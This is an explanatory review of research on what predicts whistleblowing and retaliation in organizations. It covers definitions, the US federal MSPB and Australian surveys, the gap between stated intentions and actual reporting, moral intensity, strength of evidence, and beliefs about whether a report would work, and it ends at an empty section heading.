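# What Predicts Whistleblowing and Retaliation in Organizations

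## What whistleblowing is and how researchers study it

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of an organization's wrongdoing by a current or former member. A nurse who tells a regulator about falsified patient records is a whistleblower, and so is an accountant who takes evidence of fraud to the company's board. Some reports lead to an investigation and a remedy, while others lead nowhere. Some whistleblowers suffer retaliation, which is harm done to them because they reported, ranging from shunning to dismissal or prosecution. Many employees who see something wrong never tell anyone who could act on it. Researchers call anyone who believes they have seen wrongdoing an observer, and the field's main question is why some observers report and others do not.

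*On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, Bjørkelo and Bye's review of the field's methods, traces interest in whistleblowing to the American civil and labor movements of the 1960s and 1970s. The first books collected the stories of individual whistleblowers. Systematic data came later, much of it from the US government. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 outlawed reprisals against federal employees who disclosed illegality, waste or danger, and established the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the health of the civil service. In 1980 the Board began asking federal employees what wrongdoing they had seen and what they had done about it.

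### The definition and some hard cases

Most researchers start from the definition in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the American management scholars Near and Miceli. It defines whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organization, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. Practices are "illegitimate" if they exceed the authority that members and society grant the organization. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's own products, which employees no longer accept. An employee who only suggests a better way of doing something legitimate is not a whistleblower under this definition. Someone with the power to stop the practice is not one either, because whistleblowers have to persuade others to act.

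Scholars disagree most about whether a complaint to one's own manager counts as whistleblowing. Some reserve the word for reports that leave the organization, while others accept internal reports if they go to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included reports to a supervisor because nobody had shown that these work differently from other reports, and because the organization learns from any report that someone knows about the practice and wants it to stop. American law was narrower for a time. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that an employee who tells a wrongdoer about the wrongdoer's own misconduct has made no "disclosure", a ruling that the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) explains in a footnote. Until Congress changed the rule in 2012, an employee who reported a manager's misconduct to that same manager could count as a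 whistleblower in a survey but not in court.

An anonymous leak also counts as whistleblowing if the recipient may be able to act on it. Near and Miceli cite the example of Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, though they add that anonymity may affect how much people believe a report. But one questionnaire that Bjørkelo and Bye describe defines whistleblowing for respondents as reporting openly and not for personal profit. Surveys can therefore differ on whether they count the same leak.

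The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit" (leaving) from "voice" (speaking up) as ways of responding to an organization in trouble, and whistleblowing is a form of voice. An engineer who resigns in silence is not a whistleblower, because she has disclosed nothing. If she reports the wrongdoing to a regulator a year later, she becomes one, because former members of an organization qualify.

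Some employees, such as compliance officers, report wrongdoing as part of their job. Near and Miceli count this role-prescribed reporting as whistleblowing, as long as the report discloses wrongdoing that the employee cannot stop alone. They note that employers may officially require a report but unofficially discourage it. For example, a Defense Department auditor said the department had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. William De Maria's definition, which Martin and Rifkin quote, covers only people who disclose of their own free will, which seems to exclude most routine reports. The choice of definition affects the statistics, because a sample with many auditors and safety officers will contain many reports that took little of the deliberation people usually associate with whistleblowing.

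### From noticing to reporting

Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a process with four decisions, two by the observer and two by the organization. Later models, which Bjørkelo and Bye summarize, add a point at which observers ask whether the matter is theirs to deal with. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. A member of the organization notices something.
2. The observer judges whether it is wrong. Clear evidence makes this easier, as does a conflict with the observer's own values or the organization's stated ones.
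3. The observer decides whether they have a responsibility to report. If someone is already correcting the problem, the process may end here.
4. The observer chooses a recipient, which requires knowing of one.
5. The observer reports or stays silent, after weighing how serious the wrong is, whether a report would stop it, what it would cost, and whether other work or emotional support is available.
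6. The organization responds. It decides whether to halt the practice, and whether to punish the reporter. Punishment is cheaper where the organization depends little on that person.

The sequence can repeat. An employee who gets no answer from an internal ombudsman may go to the press, and one who suffers retaliation may report it as new wrongdoing.

The most common statistic in the field, the reporting rate, is the share of observers who report. It covers only the later steps, because people who never noticed the problem, or who noticed it and thought it acceptable, do not count as observers. An organization whose staff see little of one another's work could therefore have a high reporting rate and still produce few reports.

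### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys of observers study whistleblowing most directly because they ask about real events. In the method that the MSPB made standard, respondents first say whether in the past 12 months they personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, any wrongdoing on a list. They then pick the most serious case and say whom, if anyone, they told. This separates people who reported wrongdoing, people who observed it but stayed silent, and people who saw none. The alternative is to give respondents a definition and ask whether they are whistleblowers. Bjørkelo and Bye think this may suit cross-national work better, since people in different countries may read a fixed list differently. However, it groups people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet with people who never saw any, because both answer "no".

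Surveys have weaknesses that matter for nearly every predictor. They rely on memory, and although asking only about the past 12 months limits forgetting, observers who stayed silent may remember the danger as greater than it seemed at the time, and those who reported may remember having more resolve than they did. Surveys of current employees also miss people who have left. In 2010, some federal respondents said their agency had fired them for reporting, which the MSPB called odd because a dismissed employee would be in the sample only after reinstatement or a new appointment. Such surveys probably most often miss the people who were treated worst for reporting.

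The most awkward problem is reverse causation. Surveys measure attitudes after observers have reported or kept silent, so reporting may have produced the attitude. Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had measured the predictors first and then waited to see who reported. In their example, a 1984 analysis of federal employees, people who had reported outside their agency expected the most retaliation, followed by silent observers, internal reporters, and people who had seen nothing. But the external reporters answered after reporting, and some may have been fearful because of what had happened to them since, so the result doesn't show that fear fails to deter reporting.

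Hypothetical scenarios avoid this. The researcher describes a wrong and asks what respondents would do. Their answer is called a reporting intention. In a study of Israeli officers, for instance, respondents read about a superior who falsified the running time of engines during drills. Anyone can answer, not only the minority who have seen wrongdoing, and the researcher can vary one detail at random to see how it affects the answers. This convenience has made scenarios the most common method. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of what goes into a decision to report. Of these, 54% used scenarios, 32% used general opinions about whistleblowing, and only 14% dealt with past events. The drawback of scenarios is that respondents risk nothing by saying they would report.

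Laboratory experiments expose people to real wrongdoing, or what they believe is real wrongdoing, and record what they do. In some, a student playing a manager can pocket money meant for charity, and a student playing an employee can report it, though doing so leaves both worse off. Random assignment lets researchers draw causal conclusions, and they don't have to rely on participants' memories. But the participants are mostly students, the sessions last under an hour, and no one risks a livelihood or a long friendship.

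Case studies and court or labor records use documents to trace events over years, and they show the order of those events, which a questionnaire obscures. They cannot yield a reporting rate, because they omit people who observed wrongdoing and stayed silent. The whistleblowers they include are not typical, since they were identified and then pursued a dispute. Finding them is also slow, and Oelrich (2021) notes in *Intention without action* that one research team needed four years to locate and contact 127 whistleblowers. Courts apply narrower statutory definitions than researchers do, so a lost case does not mean that no retaliation took place.

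### The large surveys

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) has run four surveys that later research uses heavily. *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981) reports the first, and *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares it with the second. *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) covers the third, and the MSPB's 2011 report covers the fourth.

| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Response rate | Saw wrongdoing in past 12 months | Observers who reported |
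|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Employees of 15 agencies | 8,592 | 66% | 45% | 30% |
| 1983 | Employees across the executive branch | 4,897 | 65% | 23% | about 30% |
| 1992 | Full-time permanent executive branch employees | 13,432 | 64% | 18% | 50% |
| 2010 | Employees of 24 departments and agencies | about 42,000 | 58% | 11% | up to 65%, on a looser count |

All four surveys used random samples, which is rare in this field, and response rates near 60% are respectable for a sensitive topic. But the surveys sampled different groups of employees. The 1980 survey covered only agencies that had inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the US government, and the 1983 survey sampled senior staff more heavily. The MSPB therefore limited direct comparisons to the 14 agencies in both surveys, where the share who had seen wrongdoing fell from 45% to 25%. In 1992 the Board left out organizations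 whose staff mostly fall outside the main civil service law, including the Postal Service and the FBI.

The fifth column also doesn't measure how much wrongdoing there was. The MSPB warned in 1993 that several employees may have seen the same act, and that one employee's answer may cover an act that happened many times. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as illegal or wasteful, and much of what they saw was ordinary waste. In 2010, 39% of observers said the most serious problem they saw was a badly managed program, while only about 5% named a specific danger to public health or safety. These numbers may therefore not apply well to grave and deliberate wrongdoing.

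The main evidence from outside the United States comes from Australia. Whistling While They Work, a project that A. J. Brown led at Griffith University, surveyed 7,663 Australian public servants with questions similar to the MSPB's. Its successor surveyed 17,778 people in 46 public agencies, companies and nonprofits in Australia and New Zealand. The second sample does not represent the workforce of either country, because the organizations had agreed to take part, and an employer that lets researchers question its staff about wrongdoing probably handles reports better than most. Comparisons between organizations in the sample are therefore more reliable than its overall percentages.

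### How many observers report

Estimates of the reporting rate run from under 30% to over 70%. Much of that spread probably comes from how researchers count.

Reporting rates in the federal surveys seem to depend on who counts as a recipient of a report. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 70% of observers told nobody in 1980 and 69% told nobody in 1983. The MSPB found that half had reported in 1992. Some of that increase may be real, since Congress had strengthened the legal protections in 1989. But the MSPB's 2011 report gives the share who "did not report" in the same 1992 survey as 40%, which makes the reporting rate 60%. The rate is probably higher because the later table includes relatives, friends and coworkers among the people an observer might have told. Someone who told only a relative about a crooked contract would be a reporter in that table but a silent observer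 under Near and Miceli's definition.

The 2010 figure has the same flaw. On the loose count, 65% of observers told someone. A third told their immediate supervisor and a fifth told a higher one, but respondents could choose several answers, so these percentages can't be added to get the strict rate, which lies somewhere between 33% and 65%. The MSPB concluded that willingness to take action that could lead to change was almost the same as in 1992.

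Other study choices also affect the measured reporting rate. Asking about the most serious incident gives a higher rate than asking about every incident, if people tend to report serious wrongs more often. The time window matters too, as does the mix of jobs, because managers and auditors are more likely to have duties that include reporting. Samples of volunteer individuals or organizations can inflate the rate. A single percentage for "how many people report" is therefore hard to interpret without the question that produced it. Comparisons between observers who answered the same questions in one survey are more reliable.

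### What people say they would do and what they do

Most of the evidence concerns intentions, so its usefulness for understanding actual whistleblowing depends heavily on whether intentions resemble actions. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is the standard reference. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and it combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what they had done.

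The threat of retaliation lowered intentions to report but had no relationship with actual reporting. Job satisfaction was unrelated to intentions (−0.01) and modestly related to actual reporting (0.19). Job level and a favorable organizational climate correlated positively with both. The average correlation between intending to report and actually reporting was close to zero (0.05).

That last number doesn't show that scenario studies are worthless, though it has long been cited as proof that they are. It comes from two studies. Bjørkelo and Bye examined one of them, a survey of fast-food workers about colleagues who stole or gave away French fries. The survey asked workers at the same sitting whether they would report this and whether they had done so in the past year. The correlation of 0.18 was therefore between present intentions and past reports, not later ones. Workers who had reported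 and regretted it would lower the correlation. Something similar happened in a study of bank employees, where those with experience of whistleblowing were less inclined to report in a hypothetical case (−0.20).

The same objection applies to the satisfaction result. Contented employees may report more readily, but it may also be that a report that went well left the reporter more content, or that unhappy reporters had quit before the survey. The weaker correlations also have a statistical explanation, since a yes-or-no outcome usually yields smaller correlations than a graded scale does. In the published studies, predictors do track intentions better than actions, but the meta-analysis cannot show how much of that difference comes from human inconsistency and how much from poor measurement.

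Experiments give cleaner evidence of a gap between what people say they would do and what they do. In one, published in 2012, three psychologists tested 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter told each student that participants in an earlier sensory deprivation study had panicked and hallucinated, and that he had refused to let two of them stop. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for a repeat of the study, without mentioning the dangers. The next room had research ethics committee forms and a mailbox, so the student could report him anonymously. Of the 149 students, 77% wrote the message without reporting him, 14% refused without reporting him, and 9% reported him. Nine of the 14 students who reported him had also written the message. The researchers described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4% expected to write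 the message, and 65% expected to report him.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, in *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), repeated the design with 600 students in Palermo, this time measuring only refusal. In the basic version 21% refused, while 86% of the students who merely read about it said that they would. Actual refusal rose to 76% when two other people refused aloud, so the situation strongly affected what students did. The researchers cautioned that the question "What would you do?" may hint that something is wrong, and that students in the room may have thought they were doing a likable man a favor. Even so, the fall from 65% to 9% in the earlier study is too large to put down to wording alone, and it happened although reporting was anonymous and put almost no burden on the student.

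Employees may be less prone to overestimate their willingness to report. Oelrich surveyed 1,416 people at private companies in China, Germany and Russia in 2017. About a fifth had suspected a significant economic crime at their current company, and they said whether they had reported it. The rest read a scenario about a similar crime and rated their likelihood of reporting it from 1 to 5. With actual reports scored as 5 and silence as 1, real cases averaged 2.70, which means a little over 40% had reported. Hypothetical cases averaged 3.35, modestly higher than real ones and only slightly above "undecided".

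Mostly the same factors predicted reporting in real and imagined cases, but their effects differed in size. Companies with a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training and likely sanctions had more reporting, while fear was associated with less. In the main analysis, the effect of fear was four times as large in real cases (−0.32) as in imagined ones (−0.08). Oelrich concluded that scenario research identifies the right factors but underestimates their effects.

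The fourfold difference is probably too high. Real decisions were scored only as 1 or 5, so they were more spread out than the scenario answers, and that alone enlarges the coefficients. After correcting for the spread, fear still weighs about twice as much in real cases as in scenarios, but the difference for compliance measures almost disappears. In one of the two alternative models that treated the scenario answers as yes or no, the difference for fear was not statistically significant. The index of fear also combined worry about consequences at work with worry that nobody would investigate properly. In addition, the employees in real cases described their fears afterward, when those who had kept silent had some reason to remember being afraid. Scenario studies are therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for estimating how much they matter, and they are poor at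 predicting how many people will report.

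## How serious the wrong appears

People who see a grave wrong are more likely to report it than people who see a minor one, although the link seems weaker among real observers than in scenario studies. Seriousness can mean the number of people hurt, the money lost or the penalty in law. Most researchers who want to separate these meanings start from Thomas Jones's *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991). Jones, a management scholar, argued that moral decisions depend on the issue as well as on the person deciding. How strongly an issue calls for a moral response is its moral intensity, which has six components:

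- *Magnitude of consequences* is the total harm to all victims. A contaminated drug that makes 1,000 patients ill has a greater magnitude than one that makes 10 patients equally ill.
- *Social consensus* is how widely people agree that the act is wrong. Nearly everyone condemns an accountant who steals from a pension fund, while colleagues may disagree about a salesman who buys a client an expensive dinner.
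- *Probability of effect* is the chance that the act will happen and cause the expected harm. A manager who disconnects a factory's only fire alarm scores higher than one who skips one of several routine checks.
- *Temporal immediacy* is how soon the harm will come. A gas leak that burns workers' lungs today is more immediate than dust that gives them cancer in 30 years.
- *Proximity* is how near the observer feels to the victims, whether socially, culturally, psychologically or physically. A payroll clerk probably feels nearer to underpaid colleagues in her own office than to underpaid workers at a foreign supplier.
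- *Concentration of effect* is higher when fewer people bear a harm of a given size. Cheating one employee out of $10,000 is more concentrated than overcharging 10,000 customers by a dollar each.

The moral intensity of a wrong is different from its seriousness under the law. *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, an article on moral decision-making, gives the example of bribing an official, which people in one country may see as a social evil and people in another may not, regardless of the law. American whistleblower law protects federal employees who disclose any violation of a rule, however small, but it covers disclosures of a danger to the public only if the danger is "substantial and specific".

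Moral intensity also differs from the amount of money lost. Bullying may cost an employer little but seriously harm one person. In the MSPB's 2010 survey, 16% of observers said nobody could put a dollar value on the worst wrong they had seen.

### Which components matter

*Moral Intensity* (Kusyk and Schwartz, 2025) reviewed 125 papers on how the six components of moral intensity affect people's awareness of a moral issue, judgment, intentions and behavior. Only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association with ethical decisions. The association was moderate for probability, immediacy and concentration, and weak for proximity.

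These papers cover ethical decisions in general, whereas *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing* applied the components of Jones's model to people judging someone else's misconduct. It found mixed support for the model. Some components mattered more than others, and those that predicted whether people thought an act was unethical differed from those that predicted whether they would report it. An observer may therefore be sure that something is wrong without becoming more willing to report it. The answers also fitted two broad dimensions, which suggests that people do not perceive the six components separately.

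Reporting can be rare even when the possible victims are close to the observer. In the Amsterdam experiment described earlier, they were the students' own friends and the harm would have come soon, yet only 9% of the students reported the experimenter. The experiment had no version with distant victims, however, so it can't show that proximity made no difference.

Reviews of the field sometimes use "moral intensity" in another sense. Nicholls and colleagues defined it as "the strength of a person's morals", which describes the observer rather than the wrong. They found that six of seven studies linked it to stronger intentions to report, and the seventh partly supported the link.

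### Scenarios and real cases

In scenario studies, seriousness has a clear effect. Brennan and Kelly (2007) found that 96% of participants would report a wrong rated very serious, compared with 70% for one rated trivial. Cahyaningtyas and Apandi (2026), in *Determinants of Individual Tendencies in Whistleblowing*, reviewed 75 studies relevant to the public sector and concluded that seriousness consistently predicts intentions to report. The effect of frequency was less straightforward, because repeated misconduct can make employees lose trust in internal channels, leaving them less willing to report inside the organization and more willing to go outside it.

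Seriousness explains much less of the variation in whistleblowing than some of the wider literature would suggest. Paolillo and Vitell (2002), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Influence of Selected Personal, Organizational and Moral Intensity Factors*, found that moral intensity explained 37% and 53% of the variation in managers' ethical intentions in two scenarios. In Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis, seriousness explained about 3% of the variation in whistleblowing. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first study used moral intensity as a whole rather than seriousness alone, and measured only intentions. Even 3% can mean a noticeable difference in reporting. If half of all observers saw a serious wrong and half reported what they saw, the reporting rates would be about 59% for serious wrongs and 41% for minor ones.

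The Australian public service survey introduced earlier gives the best detail on real cases. In *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), Wortley, Cassematis and Donkin compared 3,125 observers who did not report, 1,497 who reported outside their job duties and 619 who reported as part of their job. Those who did not report rated the wrong's seriousness at 3.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those who reported outside their duties and 4.2 for those who reported as part of their job. The first two groups differed more on seriousness than on any of ten scales of attitudes and work behavior. In a later regression on Australian public employees, perceived seriousness and being a victim of the wrong were the two strongest predictors of reporting.

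Perceived seriousness overlaps with being the target of the wrong. Among the Australians who reported wrongdoing when doing so was not part of their job, about 35% said it was directed at them, compared with 13% of those who did not report. Those who were the target also rated the wrong as more serious than other reporters did, and most of their cases were workplace grievances such as bullying. A high rating can therefore reflect a personal stake as well as harm to the public.

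American federal data show the same pattern. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, reanalyzed the MSPB's 2010 survey. They separated 1,764 observers who had told someone able to act from 1,312 who had not reported and 601 who had told only relatives, friends, coworkers or an unspecified "other". If those 601 count as silent, 48% of observers reported the wrong. Knowing how often the wrong occurred and its estimated cost significantly improved their predictions of who reported, even after they had accounted for 14 personal and organizational factors.

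All these observers described the wrong after deciding what to do about it. People who reported it may have come to see it as more serious because they made sacrifices to do so. Reprisals, which may be harsher after reports of serious wrongs, could strengthen that view. People who kept silent had a reason to play the wrong down. Dungan and colleagues raise the same problem about the moral attitudes in their data.

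This objection probably explains only part of the gap. In scenario studies the researcher chooses the wrong before anyone answers, and seriousness still matters. People justifying a report would also have reason to exaggerate how often the wrong occurred, yet the Australian reporters rated it as only slightly more frequent than silent observers did (3.1 against 3.0). Seriousness probably does increase reporting, but surveys taken afterward can't establish by how much.

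### Danger to lives

The most quoted evidence that serious harm prompts people to report is a chart in the MSPB's 2011 report. The Board asked all respondents how important nine considerations would be in encouraging them to report an illegal or wasteful activity. The chart combines the answers "very important" and "somewhat important", which the report's appendix lists separately.

| Consideration | Chart | Very important | Somewhat important |
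|---|---|---|---|
| The activity might endanger lives | 97% | 91.2% | 6.0% |
| It was serious in its cost to the government | 92% | 60.0% | 32.4% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 90% | 57.4% | 32.6% |
| It was a serious ethical violation with a small monetary cost | 82% | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Recipients would keep the reporter's identity confidential | 80% | 52.6% | 26.9% |
| The wrongdoers would be punished | 71% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
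| The reporter would have protection from reprisal | 62% | 59.3% | 2.5% |
| Management would recognize the good deed | 34% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| The reporter could receive a cash award | 16% | 6.7% | 8.9% |

All nine bars match the appendix, but the appendix seems to contain an error. The percentages for the five answers about protection from reprisal add up to only 76.9%, while every other row adds up to about 100%. The "2.5%" is probably a misprint for about 25.6%, in which case the bar should be about 85%. In 1992, 93% called such protection important.

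With the correction, danger to lives still ranks first and the cash award last. But the correction weakens the MSPB's conclusion that employees care less about personal consequences than about whether a report will lead to action. Protection from reprisal would move up to fourth, and slightly more people called it "very important" than said the same of having the problem corrected.

The 97% figure also reflects stated motives, mostly from people who had no recent wrongdoing to report. Few people would tell a government survey that danger to lives was unimportant to them. Because almost everyone gave the same answer, the figure can't be used to distinguish those who report from those who stay silent.

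People may also misjudge what drives reporting. Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about 14 possible influences and about their own willingness to report. Only concern for others and loyalty predicted that willingness, but the workers ranked these ninth and eleventh in importance.

A better test would be whether employees report grave dangers, but the survey provides little evidence on this. Only 4.6% of observers in 2010, roughly 170 people, named a danger to public health or safety, and the MSPB's report gives no separate reporting rate for them.

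Results from other surveys conflict. In the Australian data, danger to public health or safety was the worst wrong seen by 0.8% of observers who did not report and 1.8% of those who reported outside their duties. Given the size of each group, about 27 of these 52 observers reported, or roughly half, compared with a third of all observers outside reporting roles. The same calculation gives a reporting rate of about 12% for waste of work funds. This fits the idea that danger prompts reports, but 52 people are too few for a firm estimate.

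At a large American military base, however, Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004) found in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* that employees who had seen safety problems were less likely to report than those who had seen mismanagement or sexual harassment. Being a safety matter is therefore not enough to get a problem reported. But "safety problems" may include many minor hazards, so the result doesn't show that people ignore threats to life.

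### Strength of evidence

An observer also needs some evidence, and its strength is separate from the seriousness of the wrong. Evidence can be strong when the wrong is minor, as when a clerk watches a colleague falsify a trivial form, or weak when the wrong is grave, as when an auditor hears a rumor that the company is hiding deaths. Strength of evidence also differs from probability of effect, which is how likely a practice is to cause harm. An engineer may have documents proving that a colleague skipped a test and still not know whether the product will fail.

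When the MSPB asked employees in 2010 what would affect a decision to report, sufficient proof ranked first among 21 concerns. For 74% of respondents, it would matter to some or a great extent, while 58% would worry that the matter was not serious enough. American law protects federal employees even without proof, as long as a disinterested person who knew the same essential facts could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing. Some employees may therefore think they need more evidence than the law requires.

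Doubts of this kind seem to affect behavior. Dungan and colleagues combined worries about proof and worries that the matter was too minor into a four-point scale of doubt. Each additional point lowered the odds of having reported by about 17%, which would reduce a 57% chance of reporting to about 53%. The same doubts did not predict what observers said they would do in a hypothetical case. People may overlook the problem of proof until they face a real decision, but the scale can't separate weak evidence from low seriousness.

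In the Australian survey, when asked how they had learned of the wrong, 25.5% of those who reported outside their duties said they had direct evidence, compared with 9.6% of those who did not report. Some reporters may have looked for evidence because they had already decided to act.

Surveys of observers probably understate how much evidence matters, because they leave out most people who have very little of it. The MSPB told respondents not to count wrongdoing they had only read about or heard as a rumor, so an employee with a strong suspicion but no evidence would usually not appear in the reporting rate.

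### When enormous stakes produce low moral intensity

Two invented cases show how these conditions can make people less likely to report very large risks. In one, a technician at a medical device company discovers that a colleague falsified the safety test for a pump that has since injured a patient she knows. In the other, a researcher believes that his laboratory's work has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in 20 years that would kill 10 million people. By his estimate, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, far more harm than one injury.

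| Component | Falsified safety test | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | Low to moderate: one injury so far | Very high: millions of deaths |
| Social consensus | High: almost everyone condemns it | Low: experts dispute the danger |
| Probability of effect | High: the harm has happened | Low: 1%, and uncertain |
| Temporal immediacy | High: the patient is already hurt | Low: 20 years away |
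| Proximity | High: she knows the patient | Low to mixed: mostly strangers, perhaps his own family |
| Concentration of effect | High: one person bears the harm | Low: a small risk spread over a vast population |

The technician's case scores high on five components of moral intensity and the researcher's on one. A larger number of possible victims raises only the magnitude score, so moral intensity does not follow expected deaths. It may even lower the other scores, since a risk to a whole population is less concentrated and falls mostly on strangers. The probability of an unprecedented disaster is also harder to estimate, which gives colleagues more room to disagree about whether anyone is doing wrong.

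The components do not count equally, however. If the general pattern that Kusyk and Schwartz found applies to reporting, low proximity should matter little, and high magnitude should greatly strengthen the researcher's case. The main weakness of the case would then be the lack of social consensus. If the laboratory had also lied to an inspector or broken a safety rule that its staff accepted, the researcher could report that instead. More people would agree that it was wrong, and documents might prove that it happened.

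Without such a breach, he has much less evidence than the technician, who can produce the falsified test and point to an injured patient. He has only a forecast that other experts may reject.

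## Whether reporting would change anything

Some observers stay silent about a wrong they consider grave because they think a report would achieve nothing. Perceived efficacy is an observer's belief that a report would get the wrong corrected. It depends on three narrower beliefs:

- *I can make the report.* The observer knows whom to tell and can explain the problem clearly enough for that person to follow it.
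- *The recipient will act.* Whoever gets the report will look into it instead of filing it away.
- *Action will stop the harm.* The recipient has the power to end the practice, and it won't resume under another name.

A worker at a meat plant may know which agency to call about spoiled meat and expect it to fine the owner, but think the owner will pay the fine and carry on. Her report works only if it reaches the right agency, the agency acts, and the owner then changes, so moderate doubts about each step can make success unlikely. If she gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones go well, she should expect her report to have about a one-in-three chance of working (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

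### Futility and fear

Employees who think reporting is futile and those who fear punishment both stay silent, but different measures would change their minds. An anonymous hotline may reassure employees who fear punishment, but it won't persuade those who think nobody acts on the calls. News that an earlier report ended a fraud may persuade them, though it may not make the others less afraid.

The two motives also interact. Suppose that stopping a fraud is worth 100 to an observer, and that she expects to lose 30 in goodwill and promotions if she reports it. If she gives a report a 50% chance of success, its expected benefit is 50, so she reports. At 20%, the expected benefit is 20, so she stays silent. Her employer could change her mind by raising the chance of success to 40% or by reducing her expected loss to 10. If asked why she had kept quiet, she could truthfully cite either the low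 chance of success or the loss she expected.

### What federal employees said would matter

In 2010 the MSPB asked employees to imagine seeing wrongdoing the next day and to say how much each of 21 concerns would affect their decision to report it. The table groups the concerns and gives the share of employees who said each would matter to some or a great extent.

| Kind of concern | Share of respondents |
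|---|---|
| Strength of the case | Sufficient proof 74%; may not count as fraud, waste, abuse, illegality or danger 58%; not serious enough 58% |
| Usefulness of a report | Nothing would be done 54%; nothing could be done 41%; it would not happen again 35%; someone else had already reported it 34%; not knowing whom to tell 33% |
| Harm to the reporter | Relations with coworkers 41%; other retaliation 39%; suspension, demotion or firing 37%; performance appraisal 36%; less tolerance of small mistakes 35%; seeming disloyal 32%; promotion 31%; fewer favors from management 28%; performance award 25%; training 20% |
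| Wider consequences | Agency's reputation 36%; getting someone in trouble 33%; other things might come under investigation 21% |

More respondents would consider whether the recipient was unwilling to act (54%) than whether the recipient was powerless (41%) or whether they themselves knew whom to tell (33%). About a third would consider whether someone else had already reported the matter, perhaps because they think reports work but one more would add nothing. These percentages measure how many people would take a belief into account, which may differ from how many hold it.

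The MSPB concluded that employees care more about whether the agency would act than about any unpleasant consequence for themselves. That is correct when the items are compared one by one, since only 41% cited the most common personal worry. But the questionnaire split personal harm into ten items, and an employee who fears only a poor appraisal counts toward just one of them. The share with at least one personal worry must be 41% or more and could easily exceed the 54% concerned about whether the agency would act. The MSPB didn't publish that share, so we can't tell from these items whether futility outweighs fear as a whole.

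Answers to the Board's question about what would encourage a report suggest that protection from reprisal matters almost as much as having the problem corrected. With the probable misprint fixed, protection was about five points behind, and the gap was about as small in 1992.

Expectations also depend on who receives the report. More than two thirds of respondents trusted each of four federal watchdogs to take allegations seriously, while only about half trusted Congress or the media to do so. The Board suggested that civil servants may be inclined to trust other civil servants.

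### The reasons silent observers give

Most people who answered those questions had no recent wrongdoing to report. Surveys of people who saw wrongdoing and kept silent often find that futility is a somewhat more common reason than fear. *The Sound of Silence* (2016), by Canada's Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, describes a federal government survey that asked employees who had experienced harassment or similar behavior why they had taken no action. Of these employees, 54% thought that speaking up would make no difference and 45% feared reprisal.

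Gallup found a similar gap among American workers in March 2020. Of those who knew of unethical behavior at work, 47% had reported it. The most common reasons for silence were the belief that no action would follow (26%), fear of retaliation (21%) and a bad experience with an earlier report (10%). Only 3% hadn't known how to report. Respondents seem to have given one reason each, so the 10% with a bad experience could change whether futility or fear ranks first, since some of their earlier reports may have led to no action and others to retaliation.

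*Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (Ethics Resource Center, 2012) is based on a 2011 American survey with over 4,000 responses. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct*, the main reason for silence was the belief that nothing would change, and the strongest motive for reporting was confidence that the company would take corrective action.

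*Varsling i norsk arbeidsliv 2018* (Trygstad and Ødegård 2019) found that 16% of Norwegian employees had come across wrongdoing that someone ought to have stopped, and that a little over half of them had reported it. Fear of the consequences was the most important reason for not reporting. Destructive management was the most frequent problem in the survey, which may explain why fear ranked above the belief that reporting would change nothing. Fafo's *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018* points out that reporting is riskier when the boss is responsible for the wrongdoing. Ethisphere, a company that sells assessments of workplace culture, also finds that fear ranks first worldwide, although the two reasons tie among employees who aren't managers.

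Published survey figures from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American research organization, don't show whether fear of harm or disbelief in corrective action is the more common reason for silence. Its *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) covers more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 62% saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting, and 24% doubted that their report would stay confidential. If these figures describe people who kept silent, as a chart heading implies, the 38% who saw no personal risk had some other reason. The list of reasons contains only kinds of harm, but Jaeger, writing about the same survey, includes disbelief in corrective action among the top reasons, without giving a percentage.

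In the United States, the reporting rate fell from 75% in 2017 to 64% in 2023, according to ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024). Of six signs of an effective ethics program, employees' ability to raise concerns without fear had the strongest link to reporting. But none of the six directly measured whether employees expected the company to correct a problem, so the comparison can't show whether fear or futility is more strongly linked to reporting.

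All these surveys rely on self-reports, and "nothing would have changed" may sound better than "I was afraid" because it blames the employer. Some respondents probably do use futility as an excuse. But many people admit to fear in the same surveys, and in Norway it is the reason they cite most, so embarrassment can't explain all the answers about futility. Conversely, some of the effect that Oelrich attributes to fear may be due to futility, because his index of fear included the worry that nobody would investigate properly.

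### How people learn to keep quiet

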